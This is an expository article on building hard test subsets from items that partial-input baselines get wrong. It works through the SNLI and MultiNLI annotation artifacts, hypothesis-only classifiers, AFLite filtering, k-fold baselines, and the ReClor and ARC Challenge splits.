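# Hard Evaluation Subsets Built from the Failures of Partial-Input Baselines

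## The first hard subsets, in natural language inference

A hard subset is the part of a test set that a partial-input baseline gets wrong. A partial-input baseline is a model that deliberately receives only part of each input. For example, it might get only one of the two sentences when the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, or only the question when the task is to answer a question about a picture. If the task really needs the whole input, the baseline should do no better than guessing. If it does better, some feature of the part it received must correlate with the right answer. Any such feature is called a cue. The items the baseline gets right form the easy subset. Researchers then score models that receive the full input on each subset separately. A model that merely follows the baseline's cues should do well on the easy subset and badly on the hard one.

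The best-known early hard subsets date from 2018 and belong to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock is labeled entailment because it follows from the premise. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral because it may well be true, but the premise doesn't establish it. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction. The problem is that someone who reads only the hypotheses can make a fair guess at their labels.

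### How the labels got into the hypotheses

To build SNLI, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used image captions as premises and had crowdworkers write the hypotheses. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. The corpus has 570,000 sentence pairs, according to its official page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, by the Stanford NLP Group. A successor corpus, MultiNLI, is modeled on SNLI but uses more varied text. In *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman report 433,000 pairs, with premises from sources including fiction, letters, telephone speech and a 9/11 report. MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres.

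Workers with many captions to get through fall into routines. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reconstructed these routines from the words that the workers used. For every word and every label in the training set they computed the pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)},$$

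which is high when a word turns up under a label more often than it would if word and label had nothing to do with each other. They smoothed the counts heavily, by adding 100 to each, so that the lists would bring out the strongly discriminating words.

The top words for entailment are generic ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". The easiest way to write something that must be true of a dog on a beach is to say that an animal is outdoors. Entailed hypotheses also replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses tend to have extra modifiers ("tall", "sad", "popular") and superlatives. They also tend to have clauses of cause or purpose, because adding a motive is an easy way to make a sentence plausible but unproven. Contradictions often contain negation ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"). They also often contain "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity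 in a photograph, and "cat", presumably because so many photographs show dogs.

Some of this may be due to the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with sample hypotheses that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). These hypotheses already include a generic noun ("animals") and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers.

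Hypothesis length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. The effect is weaker in MultiNLI.

A feature of this kind is an annotation artifact, a cue left in a dataset by the way people wrote or collected its items. The fault is in the distribution, where "animal" appears with one label far more often than with the other two. It doesn't make any single item wrong, since a hypothesis that calls a dog an animal does follow from a premise about the dog.

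Later work on SNLI has found the same cues with other methods. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked word pairs instead of single words and found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times under contradiction in the training data and never under another label. Phrases such as "an animal" were again associated with entailment, and phrases expressing intention, such as "practicing for", with neutral.

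### A classifier that never sees the premise

To measure how much of a test set such cues can solve, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, the NLI version of a partial-input baseline. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences. In both training and testing, it predicted the label from the hypothesis alone.

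The fastText classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always answering with the most frequent label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against 35.4% and 35.2% for the most frequent label. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on fastText. It does not depend on a few giveaway words either. Among each dataset's five words most typical of contradiction, the most common appears in only 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6% in MultiNLI, so a classifier has to combine many modest cues to reach 67% on SNLI.

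In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, asked how widespread the problem was. They trained a hypothesis-only version of InferSent, a neural NLI model of the time, on ten datasets. For two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. For five, researchers had paired premises and hypotheses largely automatically, and people had only judged the pairs. The remaining three were automatic conversions of datasets made for other language tasks. The hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most frequent label on six datasets and scored exactly the same as that baseline on the other four. Its largest relative gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%. That score was close to the fastText result, which came from a quite different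 architecture.

The six successes do not all have the same cause, which affects what a hypothesis-only score can prove. In SNLI, the causes are the give-away words already described. In FN+, hypotheses were made by swapping in paraphrases, which often left broken English under the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, a dataset about the properties of participants in events, the model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and correctly rejected that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues grant that using such knowledge about the world is not strictly wrong, but an item that can be answered this way does not test inference from a premise. A hypothesis-only baseline therefore finds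 items that a model can answer without the premise, and annotation artifacts are one of several reasons it can do so.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not seem to help. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI itself and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently show patterns similar to the crowdworkers', but stronger.

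### The split and the original results

Gururangan and colleagues then turned the baseline into a sorting device. The procedure has few steps. Train fastText on the hypotheses and labels of the training set. Run it on the hypotheses of the test set. Label every item it classifies correctly Easy, and every other item Hard. If $b$ is the trained baseline and item $i$ has hypothesis $h_i$ and label $y_i$, then

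$$\text{Hard} = \{\, i : b(h_i) \neq y_i \,\}, \qquad \text{Easy} = \{\, i : b(h_i) = y_i \,\}.$$

By construction, the baseline scores 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard one, so its accuracy on the full test set determines their relative sizes. It scores 67.0% on SNLI, so about a third of that test set is hard. For MultiNLI, nearly half is hard.

They trained three strong NLI models of the period on the full original training sets and scored each on the whole test set, the easy subset and the hard subset. The models were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), all of which receive both the premise and the hypothesis. The last column below is the easy-hard gap, a model's accuracy on the easy subset minus its accuracy on the hard subset.

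| Test set | Model | Full (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
| MultiNLI matched | ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiNLI matched | DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 | 29.5 |
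| MultiNLI mismatched | ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 22.4 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis" and are worse at recognising entailment than people had believed. Part of their case is that most of the models' correct answers come from easy items. This is weak evidence on its own, because two thirds of the SNLI test set is easy, and a model that found easy and hard items equally difficult would also get two thirds of its correct answers from the easy ones. The argument therefore depends on the gap in accuracy between easy and hard items, which is large, at 20 to 30 points.

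This evidence is still indirect, since hard items might be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. A more direct test is to take the premise away from a full-input model. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes such a test on the easy and hard parts of SNLI, with an uninformative sentence replacing each premise. A model that didn't rely on hypothesis cues would then score at chance on both parts. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 23.3 points lower on the hard part than on the easy part, and did worse than random guessing on the hard part. This is what we would expect from a model that relies on the hypothesis, because the cues in hard items tend to point to the wrong label. Two other systems tested, which judge the hypothesis against generated images, stayed close to chance on the hard part. The 2018 conclusion therefore holds for at least one later and much stronger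 model, although the test only shows what RoBERTa does without a usable premise, and it might rely less on the hypothesis when it has one.

More encouragingly, the 2018 figures also suggest that better architectures improved at more than picking up hypothesis cues. On the matched MultiNLI set, DIIN scores 2.3 points higher than DAM on the easy subset and 8.3 points higher on the hard one. If the improvement came only from hypothesis cues, most of the gain would be expected on the easy subset. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because easy scores had less room to rise.

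### Use of the subsets since 2018

Gururangan and colleagues released the hard test sets and urged others to report scores on them alongside the original benchmarks, though they also warned that a hard subset may contain a new artifact. The Stanford NLP Group, which created SNLI, links to a file of the SNLI hard subset from the corpus page. Researchers score models on the full MultiNLI test set through the competition site Kaggle or the benchmark platform GLUE, and Williams and colleagues, who created the corpus, point to separate evaluations on hard matched and hard mismatched items.

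Scores on SNLI-hard rose quickly with pretrained language models. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave DIIN's 72.7% as the previous result and reported 82.3% for BERT, 83.5% for XLNet and 84.5% to 84.7% for RoBERTa, depending on the training data. All of these models were trained on other data besides SNLI, including MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. The better RoBERTa model scored 92.6% on the full SNLI test set. If a third of that set is hard, its accuracy on the easy subset must have been between 96% and 97%, about 12 points higher than on the hard subset. DIIN's gap was 20.7 points, so the gap had nearly halved within two years.

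Researchers still use hard subsets to test debiasing methods, which change the training data or training objective to make a model rely less on a known cue. *DBR* (2025), for instance, reports results on a hard part of the MultiNLI development set. But this research mostly concerns models of BERT's generation. SNLI-hard or MultiNLI-hard scores for large language models from 2025 and 2026 are difficult to find, and may not have been published.

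*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R, which are no longer recent models, on 12 test sets, none of them a hard subset. On the full SNLI test set, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.0% before fine-tuning and 92.5% after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI items; Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 82.4% to 92.6%. These scores give a lower bound for accuracy on SNLI-hard. Even if every error of the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fell in the hard third of the test set, it would still have answered about 77% of that third correctly, so its SNLI-hard score is at least that, and probably a good deal higher. For the untuned model, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 55%, which leaves a wide range of possible scores.

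Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score on SNLI by more than 7 points but lowered it by about 5 on a group of harder NLI datasets from other sources, where Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 11. One possible explanation is that the models learned SNLI's cues along with the task. Scores on the hard subset before and after fine-tuning would give direct evidence about this.

They would bear on it, however, only for the cues that fastText had used, and there are others. Gururangan and colleagues noticed one that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect: 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A model that sees the premise could exploit this overlap on both hard and easy items. FastText also missed a good deal in the hypothesis itself. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, it reached 71.8% on SNLI, 4.8 points above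 fastText. So at least 4.8% of the test set, or about a seventh of the hard subset, must be items that fastText got wrong and RoBERTa got right without the premise.

Models also differ in which cues they rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept those that were associated with a label in two separate portions of the data. They then had each pattern edited out of individual items, without changing the correct label, and measured whether a trained classifier became less confident in the label that the pattern suggests. Negation was again a cue, with the odds of contradiction 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the contradiction cues that BERT used.

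A hard subset is hard relative to one baseline, and models scored on it may take other shortcuts, reaching correct answers through cues that bypass the ability the test is meant to measure. A low score alone leaves it unclear whether a model is susceptible to shortcuts in general or only to the cues that this one classifier learned.

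## Choosing the baseline and the rule that makes an item hard

Gururangan and colleagues trained one classifier once and labeled an item hard if the classifier got it wrong. Another classifier or a stricter rule would have put different items in the subset. Anyone building a hard subset for a new test therefore has to decide what to withhold from the baseline, whether and how to train it, how strong it should be, and how often it must fail on an item for that item to count as hard.

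### What to withhold

The usual choice is to withhold the part of the input that the task is about, such as the premise in NLI or the image in visual question answering. Withholding the hypothesis in NLI would reveal little, because every SNLI premise appears with all three labels and so gives almost no hint about which one applies. The cues are concentrated in text that people wrote with a particular answer in mind, such as the SNLI hypotheses.

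When a multiple-choice question comes with a passage, a partial-input baseline can receive either the options alone or the question and the options. For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected logical reasoning questions from graduate admission exams, each with a short passage and four options. They trained three pretrained models on the options alone, and then again on the question and the options. RoBERTa scored 43.2% with the options and 45.8% with the question added, where guessing gives 25%. For BERT and XLNet, the question added a point or less. Adding the passage brought the three models to between 49.8% and 56.0%. The question probably adds so little because exam questions are formulaic, and many just ask which option would most strengthen or weaken the argument. Whether the baseline receives the question therefore matters little for ReClor, but it matters a great deal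 in a test of factual knowledge. Such a test has no passage, so the question and the options are the whole input, and only a choices-only baseline is a partial-input baseline.

A partial-input baseline misses cues that involve the withheld part of the input, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The builder can reduce this problem by giving the baseline a few crude features of the whole input. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on only the lengths of the two sentences, their mean and their difference. It reached 41.3% on the mismatched development set of MultiNLI, 6.1 points above always giving the most frequent label. They used the classifier for debiasing, but its errors could also define a hard subset, though not a very selective one, since it would contain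 nearly 59% of the items.

### Where the baseline learns the cues

A baseline trained on the benchmark's own training split, as fastText was for SNLI, usually has plenty of data and doesn't use the test items for training. It also learns the same cues that were available to full-input models trained on that split. But many recent benchmarks have only a test set. Even when a training split exists, a baseline trained on it can miss patterns peculiar to the test set, such as those that may arise when people pick the final questions by hand.

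The alternative is to look for cues inside the test set itself, with k-fold cross-validation. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend this as a check before release, and their Test-set Stress-Test applies it to image and video benchmarks. The procedure works for any task:

1. Divide the test items at random into $k$ folds of equal size. Five is a common number.
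2. Set one fold aside. Train the baseline on the items and answers of the other $k-1$ folds, without the withheld part of the input.
3. Have this baseline answer the items in the fold set aside, and record either whether each answer is right or how much probability the baseline gives to the correct one.
4. Throw the trained model away and start afresh with the next fold, until every fold has had its turn.

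At the end every item has exactly one score, and it comes from a model that never trained on that item. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the visible part of item $i$, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $b_{-f(i)}$ the baseline trained on every fold except the one containing $i$, the hard subset under the simplest rule is

$$\text{Hard} = \{\, i : b_{-f(i)}(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i \,\}.$$

Without the folds, the baseline could simply memorise the answers, and hardly any item would come out as hard.

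Information can still leak between folds in two ways. First, several items may share a source, such as questions about the same room or the hypotheses that one worker wrote for one SNLI caption. A baseline can then use what it learned from one item to answer another. Keeping all such items in the same fold prevents this. When Brown and colleagues did so for VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about indoor videos, the score of one of their baselines fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Second, hand-made features, such as how often a given object is the correct answer, can leak the held-out answers unless they are computed from the training folds only. One can test for this by scrambling the answers of the held-out fold and checking that no feature of its items changes.

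K-fold scoring can give each baseline much less training data than a large training split would. With five folds, each baseline trains on only 80% of the test set, which may be a few hundred items. A baseline that learns no cues from so few items might have learned some from more data.

The baseline that takes the least work is a pretrained language model prompted without any training. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one to clean up a large pool of machine-generated questions about images. Qwen2.5-72B was given each question and its options, told that it could not see the image, and asked for an option letter. This finds questions that general knowledge can answer, but a prompted model hasn't learned the patterns of the particular test. Brown and colleagues found that a prompted text-only model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar,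 an image benchmark designed so that its questions need the image. Both scores are close to chance. After k-fold training, the same model gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the prompted baseline alone would not have shown.

A prompted model can also fail an item by refusing to answer. When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer without the image, they counted responses with no recognisable option as wrong, and most of these were refusals. That is a reasonable way to score a model, but using it to build a hard subset would label some items hard only because the baseline refused to guess. Comparing the probabilities of the option letters avoids this problem when the model makes them available.

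### AFLite and filtering in rounds

All of these baselines go through the test once. Adversarial filtering, which removes or replaces items that a classifier predicts easily, often takes several rounds. The best-known algorithm that only removes items is AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. It runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small random part of the data (10% of the training set in the case of SNLI) and don't use that part again. Use the model to turn every other item into a vector of numbers, its features.
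2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier on the features of the training part and let it predict the labels of the held-out part. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each item $i$ a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct held-out predictions for } i}{\text{all held-out predictions for } i}.$$

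4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but only those whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach $\tau$ to fill a round, or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

The rounds are repeated because removing items changes what is predictable among the rest. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no", after which the word occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new cue. Repetition made a large difference on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the data that AFLite left, but 72.1% on an equally large set that Le Bras and colleagues made by removing the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model.

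The table gives accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering with RoBERTa features, which cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The middle column gives accuracy for a control in which the models trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items.

| | Original SNLI (%) | Random 92,000 (%) | After AFLite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo word vectors | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
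| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of RoBERTa's 30 lost points. The remaining 26 can't all be attributed to shortcuts, because AFLite's classifiers usually work from the full input, as they did here, and an item can be predictable either because it contains a cue or because the inference is easy. A classifier whose features encode that guitars are instruments will reliably label some pairs as entailment, and AFLite will remove them. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may discard easy items, and the ten-point drop for humans suggests that it does. RoBERTa's drop is also partly a result of the selection method, because its own features determined which items were removed.

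They do have separate evidence that AFLite also removes cues. They trained RoBERTa on a more mildly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. Accuracy on its three kinds of misleading item rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3%, and from 21.7% to 38.5%. On two other collections of diagnostic tests, accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction. So the filter seems to have weakened the word-overlap cue in particular.

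The SNLI data filtered with AFLite still contained hypothesis cues. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 48.5% on it, well above the one in three expected by chance, though the filtering may have left the labels unbalanced, which would explain some of the gap. A hypothesis-only hard subset contains items that one baseline couldn't answer from the hypothesis, and these may be easy for anyone with the premise. AFLite instead keeps items that are difficult for a particular full-input model, for whatever reason. One can also run AFLite on partial-input features, and Brown and colleagues use a version that does, but the published SNLI results used the full input.

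### How strong the baseline should be

A stronger baseline gets more items right and so leaves fewer hard ones. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that fastText trained on hypotheses reaches 52.5% accuracy on the mismatched development set of MultiNLI, which leaves 47.5% of the items hard. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa in the same group's *Empirical Study* reaches 60.4% and leaves 39.6%. The set has about 9,800 items, so roughly 4,700 are hard with fastText as the baseline and 3,900 with RoBERTa.

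As on SNLI, the difference in accuracy gives only a lower limit on how much the subsets differ, here 7.9% of all items. RoBERTa's 3,900 hard items could all be among fastText's 4,700, but the subsets could in principle have no items in common, since their shares add up to only 87%. Finding the actual overlap requires comparing the items themselves. The other two classifiers of Gururangan and colleagues were about as accurate as fastText, but they may not have gotten the same items wrong.

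Brown and colleagues compared individual items on VSI-Bench. They ranked the questions by how much k-fold training helped a text-only model answer them, then compared the top 1,000 across models. When they replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a language model of similar size, 59.7% of the top 1,000 stayed the same. Two training setups for the same model shared 70.9%. Unrelated rankings would share only about a fifth, so the models largely respond to the same things, but about four in ten flagged questions still depended on which of the two models was used. Agreement was far lower between a language model and a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) with hand-made features. When each selected 200 questions for removal, they had only about 19 in common, though this may be partly because they used somewhat different ranking scores. Brown and colleagues conclude that there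 is "no single correct pruned set".

A weak baseline leaves many items in the hard subset that a stronger hypothesis-only model could still solve from cues, but its successes are easier to interpret. A bag-of-words classifier such as fastText can do little except count cues, so its successes are good evidence that cues are present. A large pretrained model may instead succeed by using world knowledge to guess the missing part of the input.

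In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, using features from each of 18 pretrained models in turn. When they filtered with the strongest, a large DeBERTa model, none of the 18 scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI items, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the whole set. Stronger filters also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed about the label. Such items may be truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which.

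The choice of filter also changed which models looked best. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong filters left all models scoring between 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change the ranking. Models also did disproportionately badly when the filter used the pretrained model they were built on. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. The weakest models scored slightly lower on the items left by weak filters than on those left by strong filters. One explanation that Phang and colleagues offer is that weak filters keep items that contradict simple rules of thumb, and weak models follow those rules.

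All these filters used the full input, so the results apply to partial-input baselines only by analogy. The effect of shared pretraining is most likely to carry over, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa and a full-input RoBERTa start from the same weights and may well learn the same cues. A RoBERTa model scored on the errors of a RoBERTa baseline could then look worse than an equally good model from another family. It seems wise to use a baseline from outside the model families being tested, or to combine several baselines.

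### Luck, and where to draw the line

When a four-option question contains no cues, a partial-input baseline can only guess, and it will be right a quarter of the time. If one right answer is enough to make an item easy, a quarter of the items without cues end up in the easy subset.

With three labels, as in NLI, luck plays an even larger part. Suppose that fastText always answers correctly on a share $s$ of SNLI, where it has a cue, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy of 67% then gives

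$$s + \frac{1-s}{3} = 0.67, \qquad s \approx 0.505.$$

On this account, only half of the test set can be solved from cues, and another 16.5%, about a quarter of the easy subset, is easy by luck. The true figures will differ because cues sometimes mislead, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

The easy subset takes some sound items that the baseline guessed correctly by chance, but it takes none of the items on which the baseline follows a misleading cue, because the baseline always gets those wrong. In a four-option test with 300 items that have no cue and 100 items with a cue for a wrong option, the hard subset keeps all 100 misleading items but only about 225 of the others. The share of misleading items therefore rises from 25% to 31%, which makes the hard subset somewhat harder for models that follow cues than a random sample of the same items would be.

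The obvious remedy is to run several baselines and call an item easy only if all of them get it right. Three baselines that guess independently will all get a four-option question right with probability $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. However, this rule also counts many items with a real but imperfect cue as hard. The table compares some rules on items with no cue and on items with a cue that leads the baseline to the right option in 70% of runs, assuming that the runs are independent.

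| An item is easy if | Called easy, no cue (%) | Called easy, 70% cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| one run is right | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| at least two of three are right | 15.6 | 78.4 |
| all three are right | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| at least four of ten are right | 22.4 | 98.9 |
| at least six of ten are right | 2.0 | 85.0 |

A majority vote of three runs improves slightly on a single run in both columns. Requiring unanimity protects the sound items but lets about two thirds of the items with a cue into the hard subset. Ten runs with a fairly high threshold do well in both columns, if the runs are independent.

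Real baselines are not independent. They learn from the same training items and often from much the same pretraining text, so they tend to acquire the same preferences and apply them even where nothing supports them. In ReClor, the correct options are slightly longer on average than the wrong ones (23.06 tokens against 21.82), so models may well learn to favour long options. Three models that always pick the longest option will all be right on about a quarter of the sound items, whereas three models guessing independently would all be right on only 1 in 64.

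For ReClor, Yu and colleagues trained five choices-only baselines (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) with four random seeds each. They counted an item as easy if at least one of the five models answered it correctly under all four seeds. They reasoned that a guesser would do this on only $(25\%)^4$, or 0.39%, of the items. BERT answered an average of 432 of the 1,000 test items correctly in a single run, but only 234 in all four runs. Judged by BERT alone, nearly half of the items that would count as easy after one run would no longer count as easy after four.

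If BERT had the same 43.2% chance on every item and its runs were independent, only about 35 items would be right all four times. The actual number is much closer to the 246 expected from a model that always gets about 24% of the items right and guesses afresh on the others in each run. Some of that 24% may be sound items, without a cue, on which all four copies of BERT settled on the same option and happened to be right. More seeds can't distinguish these from items with a cue, because a preference that BERT acquires in every run produces the same results as a cue.

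Using different architectures helps more, but the models' items still overlap. Each of the five models had between 200 and 245 items that it always got right, and together these made up 440 different items. The total would have been at most 245 if all five had found the same items, and about 727 if each model's items had been drawn at random. The models evidently share many cues, but each also uses some that others don't, which is why Yu and colleagues pooled them. The pooled rule seems to have caught most of the cues that choices-only models of that time could learn. Larger versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which were not used in the sorting, scored between 21.3% and 24.6% from the options alone on the hard subset, about the same as guessing, and between 66.1% and 69.5% on the easy subset.

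A common way to get repeated runs from a prompted model is to shuffle the options. Yang and colleagues asked their text-only model each question ten times, in a new order each time, and discarded the question if the model's accuracy was above a limit set slightly higher than chance. Shuffling works well against a preference for a position. With four options, a model that always picks the first one will be right in about a quarter of the runs, so the question is kept. Shuffling doesn't help against a preference for an option's content, because the longest option, for example, is still the longest in any position. A limit close to chance also discards many sound questions. If four right answers out of ten were enough to discard a question, guessing alone would remove 22.4% of them. This is acceptable when questions are easy to generate, as they were for CaptionQA, but it would be wasteful with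 a few hundred questions written by experts.

Researchers can score each item by the probability that the baseline gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers. A single run then separates confident successes from narrow ones, and researchers can check whether their conclusions hold when they move the threshold. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) similarly ranks SNLI items by a continuous measure of their difficulty for BERT. One of the hardest items pairs the premise "A woman in a striped shirt holds an infant" with the hypothesis "A person is watching TV" and is labeled neutral. In SNLI, "tv" is typical of contradictions, so the cue seems to point to the wrong label here, though the label itself is debatable. The paper mentions another item whose label is plainly wrong. A threshold that admits only the baseline's most confident errors may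 therefore collect label errors along with misleading cues.

Some items can be left out of both subsets. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues sort items by explicit word patterns and leave out any item that has both a pattern pointing to the correct label and a pattern pointing to a wrong one. Votes or probabilities can be used in the same way, with an item counted as easy if the baselines nearly always get it right, hard if they nearly always get it wrong, and neither if they are divided. A gap between the two subsets is then less likely to reflect the luck of a particular run. But the items on which baselines are divided include most of those without any cue, so the hard subset would consist mainly of items that mislead the baseline. A low score on it would be weak evidence of how a model does when cues are merely absent.

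## Hard subsets of text question-answering benchmarks

A reading-comprehension item can have three parts: a passage, a question about it, and a set of options. This allows more partial-input tests than an NLI item, which has two parts, only one of which is worth withholding. Withholding the passage tests whether general knowledge and the options are enough to answer the question. Withholding the question tests whether the passage gives the answer away, for instance because it contains only one name. Withholding both tests whether the right option looks different from the wrong ones.

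A builder can also withhold most of the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an item about the film *Spectre*, with a question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The model correctly answered November 2014 from either the full question or the word "When" alone, because the passage contains only one date.

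*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) instead keeps both parts but pairs each question with another question's options. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance, while one that picks answers from the options alone would score as well as before.

Some published hard subsets are built from the failures of weak solvers rather than partial-input baselines. A weak solver receives the whole input but is too crude to do the task properly.

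### The ARC Challenge set

The best-known weak-solver subset is probably the Challenge portion of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two solvers on 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9.

The retrieval solver joins each option to the question and searches a web corpus of 50 billion tokens with the combined text. It picks the option whose best-matching sentence gets the highest score from the search engine. The co-occurrence solver uses pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues applied to words and labels, to measure how much more often a phrase from the question and a phrase from an option occur within ten words of each other than expected by chance. It picks the option with the highest average across these phrase pairs.

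The Challenge Set contains only questions that both solvers got wrong, 2,590 in all. The other 5,197 form the Easy Set. For example, the Easy Set includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because the corpus contains many sentences saying that barometers measure air pressure. The Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. No sentence in the corpus says that this is luster, and "mineral" occurs more often near the wrong option "hardness" than near "luster".

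Both solvers receive the question and the options, so neither is a partial-input baseline. Their failure on a question suggests that looking up a sentence or matching associated words won't answer it, but doesn't show whether the options contain cues to the answer. A question goes in the Easy Set if either solver answers it correctly, so two solvers that guessed independently would put $1-(3/4)^2$, or about 44%, of four-option questions there.

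| Solver | Challenge (%) | Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original corpus (used for sorting) | 1.0 | 74.5 |
| Co-occurrence (used for sorting) | 2.0 | 77.8 |
| Retrieval, new science corpus | 20.3 | 62.6 |
| Decomposable Attention | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| BiDAF | 26.5 | 50.1 |
| TableILP | 27.0 | 36.2 |
| DGEM | 27.1 | 59.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

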